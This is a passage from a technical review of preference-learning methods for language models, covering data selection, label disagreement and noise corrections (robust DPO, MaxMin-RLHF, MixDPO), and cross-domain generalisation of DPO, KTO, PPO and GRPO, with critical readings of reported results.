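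Qi and colleagues did test different abilities separately in their reward-model experiments, where they trained Gemma-2-2B on the same selections and measured its accuracy on each of the four parts of RewardBench. The model trained on the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps was more accurate than the one trained on the full dataset on safety in all four cases, and on difficult chat questions in three. It was less accurate on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, in every case. Their results table also includes DiverseEvol, a method that selects examples as different from one another as possible.

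| Dataset | Lowest-gap 10% | Random 10% | DiverseEvol 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 55.3% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 56.2% |
| Skywork | 61.4% | 63.4% | 64.2% | 83.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 69.0% | 68.9% | 67.8% | 70.6% |
| RLHFlow | 69.9% | 75.6% | 70.4% | 77.2% |

The 22-point drop on Skywork comes mostly from having less data, since training on a random tenth of the pairs lowers the score by 20 points. On RLHFlow, most of the loss comes from the selection rule. Training on a random tenth lowers the score by less than 2 points, and choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps lowers it by nearly 6 more. This would happen if the ranking model gave the dataset's reasoning pairs large gaps, which would exclude them from the selection. Counting the selected pairs by task would show whether this is the reason.

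Selecting for variety did not reliably protect reasoning performance either. DiverseEvol beat the lowest-gap rule on three datasets, but on RLHFlow it was far behind the random sample. Its overall RewardBench score was 0.5 to 1.7 points higher than the random sample's on all four datasets. But when Qi and colleagues trained policies with DPO, DiverseEvol beat random selection on AlpacaEval only for SHP. Varied data seems to have helped the reward model somewhat more than the policy, although a single chat benchmark is a poor test of what a policy gains from variety.

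A simple precaution is to rank pairs within each task and keep the same fraction from each. This preserves the original mix, but it doesn't guarantee enough pairs for tasks that need more. A tenth of Skywork was too little for reasoning, even when chosen at random.

There is limited but encouraging evidence that the gains carry over to other models and benchmarks. Training on high-PVar prompts worked better than training on random ones for both Llama and Mistral, and on both chat benchmarks. Qi and colleagues report that the implicit-gap method also worked with different pairs of ranking models, and that keeping 10–15% of the data gave the best results. But their main DPO results come from one trained model and one chat benchmark. In both papers, the models trained with DPO had seven or eight billion parameters.

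### Scaling reward-model data to millions of pairs

A dataset can contain less information than its number of pairs suggests. Five answers to one prompt make ten possible pairs, but under the Bradley-Terry model they have only four independent differences in reward. The other six comparisons help average out labelling errors but add no new answers. Ten prompts with one pair each provide ten independent differences and cover ten subjects, but give less information about each one.

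Much larger datasets have mainly been used to train reward models. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million pairs from public forums. They got steadily better at spotting deceptively attractive answers as the amount of data and the size of the model increased. On questions with well-defined answers, the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear scaling trend.

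*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) combines this scale with selection. Its developers assembled 40 million pairs, had people verify some of the labels, and used language models to extend those judgements to the rest. They trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million of the pairs, and attribute the results to careful curation as well as the amount of data. They kept about 65% of the pool, a much larger share than the 10% that worked for DPO on chat benchmarks.

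## Disagreement and mistakes in the labels

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't tell a developer what to do when the labels conflict. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives them equal probability. Out of a large number of labels, 70% favour A and 30% favour B. The DPO loss is lowest when the reward margin is log(7/3), so with β at 0.1 the odds of A against B become

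$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}800$$

If everyone really prefers A and the 30% of labels favouring the other answer are mistakes, it does little harm that the model almost never gives that answer. But if those labels come from people with different values, the model has almost stopped giving the answer they want.

Both explanations fit the pairs equally well. A developer could tell them apart by asking each labeller to judge the same pair twice. If the minority labels are independent slips, labellers will give the same answer both times only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the labels reflect firm convictions, they will always give the same answer. Recording who gave each label also helps, because someone with different values will tend to make similar choices on related prompts. However, a labeller who misread the instructions will also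 be consistent.

### How pooled labels combine

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as the labeller's identity, instructions or carelessness. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. The average benefit of mentioning it is then 1.2 units, but only 20% of labels favour doing so. At β = 0.1, DPO would shift the odds against mentioning it by a factor of about a million.

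A reward model combines conflicting labels in a predictable way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here *p* is the share of labels that favour *a* over *b*, so the Borda count is the average share of comparisons an answer wins. The proof assumes unlimited labels, spread evenly over all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

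The Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote when there are two answers, but can go against the majority when there are three. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the flatbread recipe first, the yeast advice second and the advice to bake the dough anyway last. The other 40% rank the yeast advice first, the advice to bake anyway second and the flatbread recipe last. Most labellers prefer the flatbread recipe to the yeast advice, but the yeast advice wins 70% of its comparisons on average and the flatbread recipe only 60%. The reward model therefore scores the yeast advice highest. If the developer removed the advice to bake anyway, which nobody ranks first, the flatbread recipe would win.

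Labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer baking anyway over the yeast advice, the yeast advice would drop to 40% and their favourite would come first.

If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by average benefit. In general, though, no method can reliably recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

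Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. They then calculate *r*², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. HH-RLHF is a good test because its labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for both together. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the combined data in the first version and the harmlessness pairs in the second both gave 0.53, *r*² is useful only for comparing datasets under the same version. It also can't separate disagreement from carelessness, because both widen the distributions.

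The researchers also used the distributions to score answers cautiously, by the bottom 1% of each answer's possible scores. They tested this rule on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The cautious rule reduced this to 20.3% in one version and 13.4% in the other, while accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell from 68.2% to about 66%. The researchers did not train a policy with these scores.

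### Group-robust optimisation

If a developer knows which group each labeller belongs to, the loss can protect the worst-served group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the highest DPO loss of any group:

$$\min_\pi \max_{g}\; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

where D_g contains the pairs from group *g*. They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation, the online method with the same initials. During training, each group has a weight that grows with its accumulated loss, much as in AutoMixAlign.

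In the 70/30 case, this objective alone would teach the policy no preference between A and B. A move towards either one raises the loss of the group that wants the other, so the highest group loss is lowest when the policy stays at even odds. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the labeller's group to the prompt, so that the policy can learn to give A to one group and B to the other. The group weights then mainly help groups that have few pairs or whose preferences are hard to learn.

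In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method beat both ordinary DPO and a version that weighted each pair by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage was clearest when the groups differed in both size and difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues also used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google. An IPO version of their method gave the worst-served country a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO, on average over five runs. They always used a country's most popular answer as the chosen one, so the training data did not reflect disagreement within a country.

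The method also depends on the quality of each group's labels. If 30% of one group's labels are wrong at random, its average loss can't fall below about 0.61 however well the model learns, while the loss of a group with clean labels can approach zero. The group weights will then keep shifting towards the group with the noisy labels. AutoMixAlign reduces this problem by subtracting a specialist model's loss, but this method uses the raw loss. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for the worst group may lower average performance, and they offer a compromise between the two goals, controlled by a setting that the developer has to tune.

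### Finding the groups with MaxMin-RLHF

Often a dataset records who gave each label but not which group they belong to. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, infer the groups from the labels:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects.
2. Assign each labeller to the reward model that best predicts all their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the labellers assigned to it.
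4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

The method needs several labels from each person. Suppose that when one group's reward model gives a labeller's choice a probability of 70%, the other group's model always gives it 30%, and vice versa. A single label then favours one group by only 7 to 3, but if seven of a person's ten labels favour the same group, the ten together favour it by about 30 to 1.

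PPO then trains a single policy to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on how much a group loses when one reward model is used for everyone. The bound is higher when the group's preferences are more distinctive and when more of the labels come from other people. In a two-group version of the 70/30 case, it is 7/3 times as high for the minority as for the majority.

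In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated the labellers, using written descriptions of each group's preferences. With 60 labellers from two groups, the method had assigned every labeller to the correct group after four rounds. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point, Tulu2-7B, when GPT-4 judged by each group's preferences.

| Training | First pair of groups | Second pair | Third pair |
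|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equally large | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

When one group was ten times as large, the smaller group was worse off than with the untrained model in all three cases. The first row is probably the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because the clustering experiments used groups of equal size. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raised the win rate of the second group in each pair by 2 to 8 points. These gains are uncertain because the test had only 50 prompts, which gives each win rate a standard error of about seven points.

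Rewards are also hard to compare across groups, because adding the same number to all of one reward model's scores doesn't change the preferences it predicts but can change which group appears worst off. If two groups' average scores are 1.2 and 0.8, training favours the second group, but adding 1 to every score from the second group's reward model makes training favour the first. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, which the labels can't determine. Ramesh and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the DPO loss depends only on differences between rewards.

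The developer also has to guess the number of groups. If there are too few reward models, groups with different values have to share one. If there are too many, one may be fitted mainly to careless labellers, and training will then favour their preferences whenever they appear to be the worst-off group. *MPO* (2025) also objects that training several reward models and running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

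### MixDPO and the datasets built for disagreement

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, try to account for differences between people without identifying groups. They replace DPO's fixed β with a distribution that the training program learns along with the policy:

$$L_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

where Δ is the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. They tried two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma. Both allow only positive values of β, so people can differ in how strongly they prefer the better answer, but not in which answer they think is better. In the 70/30 case, with the log-normal distribution at its starting values, the best policy still favours A by about 2,100 to 1.

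The distribution changes how much influence each pair has. With the gamma version at its starting values, a pair that the policy ranks wrongly by 100 on the log scale gets about a sixth of the weight it would get under ordinary DPO. This limits the harm from mislabelled pairs, but it can also reduce the influence of people whose preferences the model hasn't learned.

Two of the three test datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were designed to record disagreement. PRISM contains conversations with more than 1,500 people and information about their backgrounds and values. Some conversations had no set topic, some were about the person's values, and others were about controversial subjects. Community Alignment has judgements from 3,196 people in several languages, on prompts meant to bring out cultural differences. Imai and colleagues used only the English part. The third dataset, HH-RLHF,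 relied on about 115 crowdworkers and doesn't record who gave which label.

They trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on each dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the results with the SFT model on 425 prompts.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
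| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain of 11.2 points, for Pythia on PRISM, is uncertain. For the same settings, the paper's appendix reports 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version, a gain of only 5.3 points. The appendix also reverses the log-normal version's small lead on HH-RLHF with Pythia. The gamma version's large losses on HH-RLHF appear in both sets of results, so a poor choice of distribution can make results much worse. Learning the distribution may also be unnecessary, since a fixed log-normal distribution scored 63.5% for Pythia on PRISM in the appendix, against 61.0% for the learned one.

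A more basic limitation is that one judge model decided every comparison, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the trained model serves the different people in PRISM better. To address this, Imai and colleagues also measured how much more probability the trained model gave to each person's preferred answer. For Pythia on PRISM, both versions of MixDPO raised this margin on average across groups defined by age, sex, education and employment. But margins can grow without the model ranking many more pairs correctly, as Chen and colleagues found with DPO.

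MixDPO usually learned the smallest spread of β on HH-RLHF, which Imai and colleagues take as evidence that the dataset's preferences are more uniform. But Siththaranjan and colleagues found strong hidden context in the same dataset, where helpfulness and harmlessness can favour opposite answers. MixDPO would miss such conflicts because it models only the strength of preferences.

### Correcting for a known rate of mistakes

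If the minority labels are mistakes, a developer can correct the loss instead. Let L⁺ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, L⁻ the loss with the label reversed, and ε the probability that a label is wrong. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the two losses. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract one from the other:

$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)L^+ + \varepsilon L^- \qquad\qquad L_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L^+ - \varepsilon L^-}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

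The subtraction cancels the effect of wrong labels on average. Suppose T is the DPO loss with the correct label and F the loss with the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε, the label is correct and robust DPO computes ((1 − ε)T − εF)/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε, the label is wrong and T and F swap places. In the average over both cases, the F terms cancel and T is multiplied by ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1, so the average loss is T.

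The two methods move the 70/30 case in opposite directions.

| Loss | Preference for A that it fits | Odds of A against B at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 66% | 760 |
| DPO | 70% | 4,800 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 75% | 59,000 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.2 | 83% | 9.8 million |

If 75% of people prefer A and one label in ten is wrong, 70% of the labels will favour A (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70). Robust DPO corrects for this when ε, the assumed share of wrong labels, is set to 0.1. But if the developer sets ε to 0.3, the loss treats every label for B as a mistake, and the optimal odds of A over B become infinite. With a higher ε, the average loss can fall without limit. If the 30% who chose B are a group with other values, robust DPO removes their answer even faster than DPO does. Setting ε too low is less dangerous, because it only leaves some of the noise uncorrected.

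The two losses also treat well-ranked pairs differently. DPO weights each pair by σ(−margin). Conservative DPO subtracts ε from this weight, so at ε = 0.1 it stops widening a margin at about 2.2, much as IPO stops at its target. Robust DPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the weight, which is 0.125 at ε = 0.1 and 2 at ε = 0.4. It therefore keeps pushing to widen every pair's margin, however large, even when the label is wrong.

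Noisy labels are less informative than clean ones, even with a corrected loss. According to the error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This is about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of the labels are wrong, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Researchers tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, after flipping 40% of 10,000 clean labels. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. When the researchers used the same corrections to train a reward model for PPO, the conservative version raised the result from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust version raised it to 0.94. The conservative loss helped PPO but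 not DPO. The task was easy, the flip rate was known, and the researchers had removed all close comparisons.

The true rate of wrong labels in HH-RLHF is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues assumed it was 10%. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved on the SFT model's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The researchers suggest choosing the assumed error rate, ε, by testing several values on held-out data. Using a single value still means assuming that mistakes are equally common everywhere, although people probably make more of them when two answers are close.

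### How much noise ordinary training can withstand

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study training on noisy labels without a correction. At first, random label flips mostly slow learning. With a flip rate of ε, the average first update points in the same direction as with clean labels but is 1 − 2ε times as large. For example, flipping 30% of the labels reduces it to 40% of its normal size.

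As in their work on the number of values a model can learn, Im and Li represent prompts as clusters of embeddings and bound the error on new pairs. For two clusters that have opposite preferred answers and lie far enough apart, they prove with high probability that

$$\text{error} \le c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad \text{if} \quad \varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

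where *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, *N* is the number of pairs and *c* is a constant. The flip rate appears only in the condition on the right. Until it reaches that limit, the guaranteed error stays the same, and more pairs or tighter clusters bring the limit closer to one half. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels therefore takes about 16 times as many pairs. This is the same dependence on noise as in the bound for robust DPO.

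The theorem covers early training with fixed embeddings, and it doesn't give the constants a developer would need to calculate the limit. It also assumes that mistakes are independent of the prompt. If labellers consistently misjudge one kind of question, the average update for that kind can point the wrong way, and more labels will only reinforce the mistake.

Im and Li tested the theory on artificial data and on two of Anthropic's persona datasets, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. They trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC, an offline method that stops increasing the margin once it passes a set value. In the dataset about willingness to make acausal trades, which are bargains between parties that can't communicate, the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart. In the dataset about removing safety precautions, they were only 5.1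 apart, and accuracy began to fall at a lower flip rate.

The distance depends on the model as well as the data. It was smaller in Llama-3.2-3B and larger in the instruction-tuned 8B model, and models with a larger distance were more robust to noise. Im and Li suggest measuring the distance before training and using a noise-corrected loss if it is small. This check would take little compute, but their evidence comes from statements with a yes-or-no answer, and they measured how well models rank pairs, not the quality of the answers the models write.

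Developers also need to estimate the flip rate. Im and Li cite estimates that more than a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels are noise. But if the data doesn't record who gave each label, both such estimates and reward-model audits of the labels can count honest disagreement as error.

### Guarding against a shift in the data

Distributionally robust DPO prepares for training data that misrepresent future users. It minimises the worst average loss over every distribution *Q* within a distance ρ of the training distribution *P*:

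$$\min_\theta \max_{Q:\, D(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta,z)\big]$$

The distance *D* determines which changes the method guards against. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) develops one version with KL divergence and another with Wasserstein distance. With KL divergence, *Q* can give existing pairs more or less weight but can't contain new ones. Wasserstein distance depends on how far examples are moved, so *Q* can also contain altered pairs close to the originals. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against a change in prompts with total variation distance, which limits the share of probability that can move.

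*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows only the label probabilities to change. The paper argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers, but not about what people prefer. The method needs an estimate of how likely people are to prefer one answer over the other in each pair. *TPO* (2026) protects against changes in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels.

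A larger radius ρ makes the policy more cautious. In the 70/30 case, a KL radius of 0.023 allows the true split to be as close as 60/40, and the best policy then favours A by about 58 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. A radius of 0.087 allows an even split, so the policy stays at the reference model. Too small a radius offers little protection, while too large a radius prevents the policy from reflecting a real majority. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this caution can reduce average performance, and that a Wasserstein distance may not match people's sense of which examples are similar.

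Mislabelled pairs are a further problem because the worst-case distribution gives more weight to pairs with a high loss. In the KL version, a pair's weight is proportional to the exponential of its loss divided by a temperature that depends on ρ. At a temperature of 1, a mislabelled pair with a margin of −3 gets about 20 times the weight of a correct pair with a margin of 3. If 5% of the pairs were mislabelled in this way, they would get about half the total weight. The method therefore suits a dataset with careful labels but the wrong mix of people or prompts, and it can make random labelling mistakes more harmful.

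### Whether one policy can serve conflicting groups

An objection to all these remedies is that no loss can train a policy to give two groups opposite answers to the same prompt if the policy doesn't know who is asking. If everyone in the 70/30 case is satisfied only by their preferred answer, such a policy can't reliably satisfy both groups.

| Policy | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone |
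|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| A 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| A half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

One reply is that developers should choose between such policies openly. DPO comes close to the first at β = 0.1 and gives the second at β = 1, so β, which is usually used to limit drift, also affects how much a minority counts. A max-min rule gives the third if both groups value their preferred answer equally. Chakraborty and colleagues base their max-min objective on the egalitarian principle that a society should do as much as possible for its worst-off members. But the rule's result doesn't depend on group size, so a group of 1% would also get its answer half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

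Conditioning the policy on the user avoids the conflict. Ramesh and colleagues do this by adding the user's group to the prompt. But the developer then has to know or guess each user's group when the model is in use. A wrong guess produces an answer meant for another group, and even a correct guess produces an answer that doesn't suit users who disagree with most of their group.

Personalisation goes further by training a separate policy or reward model for each person. Chakraborty and colleagues cite several projects of this kind. This approach needs a lot of data, because each new set of values requires its own pairs and few users will label hundreds of answers. A compromise that needs less data is to assign a new user to an existing group from a few labels, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for the labellers they had kept out of training.

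Groups with conflicting preferences also rarely disagree about everything. For the first pair of groups tested, the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. If the groups had disagreed about every comparison, these figures would add up to 100%. They add up to 117.5%, so both groups preferred that model's answer on at least 17.5% of the prompts.

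## Testing models outside the domain they were trained on

Even when labellers agree, they judge only the prompts they are given, and users will ask about other things. An experimenter can measure how a method copes by training a model on preference pairs from one kind of task (the source domain) and testing it on another (the target domain). The generalisation gap is the score on the source domain minus the score on the target domain. Coverage theory gives some reason to expect smaller gaps from online methods, because their KL penalty applies to answers outside the dataset. However, that argument is about new answers, and a new domain also has new prompts.

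### An early comparison of RLHF with imitation

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares three methods of summarising Reddit posts with LLaMA 7B. The first is SFT alone, on roughly 120,000 posts with summaries. The second follows SFT with PPO, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. The third, best-of-16, leaves the SFT model unchanged, has it write 16 summaries and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against human-written ones, for both Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail news articles.

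Best-of-16 did best on both Reddit and news summaries, followed by PPO and then SFT. All three did worse on news by similar amounts. The reward model transferred well. It agreed with human labels on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs, and people also agree with one another less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit). Since best-of-16 dropped as much as SFT did, Kirk and colleagues conclude that its drop on news came from the SFT model that wrote the candidates.

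The tests on general instructions used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. On AlpacaEval's instructions, the gaps were again similar, although PPO's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on the source domain. On a harder test, where each instruction has several steps that build on one another, PPO's performance fell much less than SFT's.

These results favour preference training over imitation when the new prompts are very different. They don't show that online methods beat offline ones, because the experiments included no method like DPO. PPO's advantage on news may also depend on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 24% of the time and the SFT model's only 8% of the time. Human labellers preferred each model's summaries to the human-written ones 30% of the time, which gives no sign of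 an advantage for PPO, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

### Five preference methods on the same transfer

Karouzos and colleagues compared SFT with five preference methods: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, starting from base versions that had only learned to predict text. In the first of three transfers between domains, the models trained on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries and then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one. The table shows win rates when both SFT and preference training used only the source domain.

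| Method | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | 41.78 | 39.14 | 2.64 |
| SFT only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 |
| DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 |
| KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 40.88 | 39.64 | 1.24 |
| ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 67.27 | 54.00 | 13.27 |
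| PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 |
| GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO have almost the same win rate on news, between 58.1% and 59.7%, even though the gap on Llama makes DPO look about eight times as fragile as GRPO. Even with 1,000 test articles, each win rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences between them don't establish an order.

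The gaps differ because the methods' results differed on Reddit, the training domain. Compared with the SFT model, all three methods gained 22 to 24 points on news. On Reddit, DPO gained 30 points, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. GRPO's gap is therefore small because it gained little on Reddit, and PPO's is negative because it lost points there. Someone who needs only news summaries has no clear reason to prefer any of the three, but DPO is the better choice for someone who needs both kinds. The online methods were more robust only in the sense that their scores changed less between domains.

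They did beat the other two offline methods on news. ORPO's score in the table may understate its performance, since its designers meant it to replace a separate SFT stage. Without that stage, it scored 47.60 on news instead of 35.30. DPO and KTO did worse without SFT, scoring 38.29 and 41.00.

On OLMo, the pattern reverses. DPO has almost no gap, while GRPO has a gap of 8.30. DPO's gap is small because training barely changed the model, which scored about as well as the untrained one in both domains. ORPO has the largest gap, but its win rate on news is 11 points higher than any other method's.

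### What else the gap measures

A generalisation gap also depends on how hard the human-written answers are to beat. Reddit users write short summaries of their own posts, while the news summaries come from a publisher. Llama already had a gap of 29 points before any training, and after DPO the gap was only 2.8 points larger.

A later experiment gives better evidence of this effect. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama only on a larger model's summaries of news articles, and it won 95.70% of comparisons on Reddit and 83.37% on news. Unfamiliarity with news can't explain the 12-point gap. Testing each transfer in both directions would help to distinguish good generalisation from an easy test, but they tested each in only one.

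Training settings may also have affected how the methods ranked. The main text gives one learning rate for all three offline methods, but an appendix to a later version lists a rate for DPO and ORPO that is 12.5 times the rate for KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead recommend a higher rate for KTO than for DPO. If the appendix is right, KTO may have been trained too little to perform as well as it could.

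### From engineering to cooking, and from cybercrime to violence

The second transfer used questions and answers from SHP, with AskEngineers as the source domain and AskCulinary as the target. Most gaps were small. On Llama, the gap was −0.72 for DPO and 2.08 for KTO, although GRPO did 7.11 points better on cooking than on engineering. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the qualities people reward in advice, such as clarity and directness, carry over more easily than the conventions of news writing.

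A less favourable explanation is that the models learned little from training, so there was little to transfer. Before any training, Llama won 61.37% of comparisons on cooking questions. The best result after training on engineering pairs was 62.00%, with GRPO. DPO didn't help on engineering questions either, scoring 60.73% against 60.74% for SFT. With OLMo, SFT on engineering answers reached 64.35% on cooking questions, and every preference method then lowered that score by at least 5.8 points. A small gap in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that preference training generalises.

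In the third transfer test, models trained on about 12,300 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs about cybercrime answered prompts about violence and physical harm. An OpenAI moderation model checked whether the replies were harmful. KTO did well, although it had trailed DPO on Llama's summaries. KTO learns from single answers instead of pairs, which may suit safety better than summarisation, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The moderation model also doesn't measure usefulness, so an incoherent reply could count as safe.

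### Imitating the target domain first

Developers who enter a new domain often have examples of good answers but no preference labels. Karouzos and colleagues tested adding such examples to the SFT data while keeping the preference pairs from the source domain.

On Llama, SFT on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries raised the win rate on news from 36.07% to 57.31%. DPO on Reddit pairs then raised it to 68.50%, compared with 60.74% for GRPO and 58.10% for PPO. On OLMo, DPO again did best, with 66.90% compared with 55.87% for GRPO. DPO also had the largest gap between Reddit and news win rates on both models, about 20 points, so choosing the method with the smallest gap would have ruled out the one that performed best on news.

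The OLMo results may be unreliable. On Reddit posts, DPO took the model trained with SFT on Reddit alone from 43.09% to 40.74%, but it took the model trained with SFT on the mixture from 41.50% to 87.78%. The two models started with almost the same score, so it is hard to see why DPO failed on one and worked so well on the other. A badly chosen setting or a failed run could explain the difference, and either would also cast doubt on the reversed pattern in the table.

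The order of training mattered too. Llama scored 56.40% on news after SFT on news and then on Reddit, but only 35.22% when the order was reversed. Karouzos and colleagues think the later training on news eroded the summarising skill learned from Reddit, but the low score is odd because SFT on news alone reached 54.90%. More usefully, they found that adding a round of Reddit SFT between the news SFT and DPO raised the final win rate on news from 56.82% to 65.56%. This may have helped because DPO then started from a model that already wrote answers like those in the preference pairs.

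### Pseudo-labelling

A developer can go further and generate preference pairs for the target domain without asking anyone for labels. The version of pseudo-labelling that Karouzos and colleagues used has four steps:

1. A larger model, the teacher, writes three answers to each prompt from the target domain. The teacher here was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.
2. Each of the teacher's answers becomes a chosen answer. The human-written answer already in the dataset becomes the rejected one, and nobody compares the two.
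3. The developer fine-tunes the smaller model on the teacher's answers.
4. Preference training on the new pairs follows.

This produced the highest win rates on news. On Llama, DPO rose from 58.09% to 78.50% and GRPO from 58.78% to 80.19%, but SFT on the teacher's answers, without preference training, reached 83.37%. KTO and ORPO came close to that figure but did not exceed it. On Llama, the benefit therefore came from imitating the teacher, and DPO reduced it.

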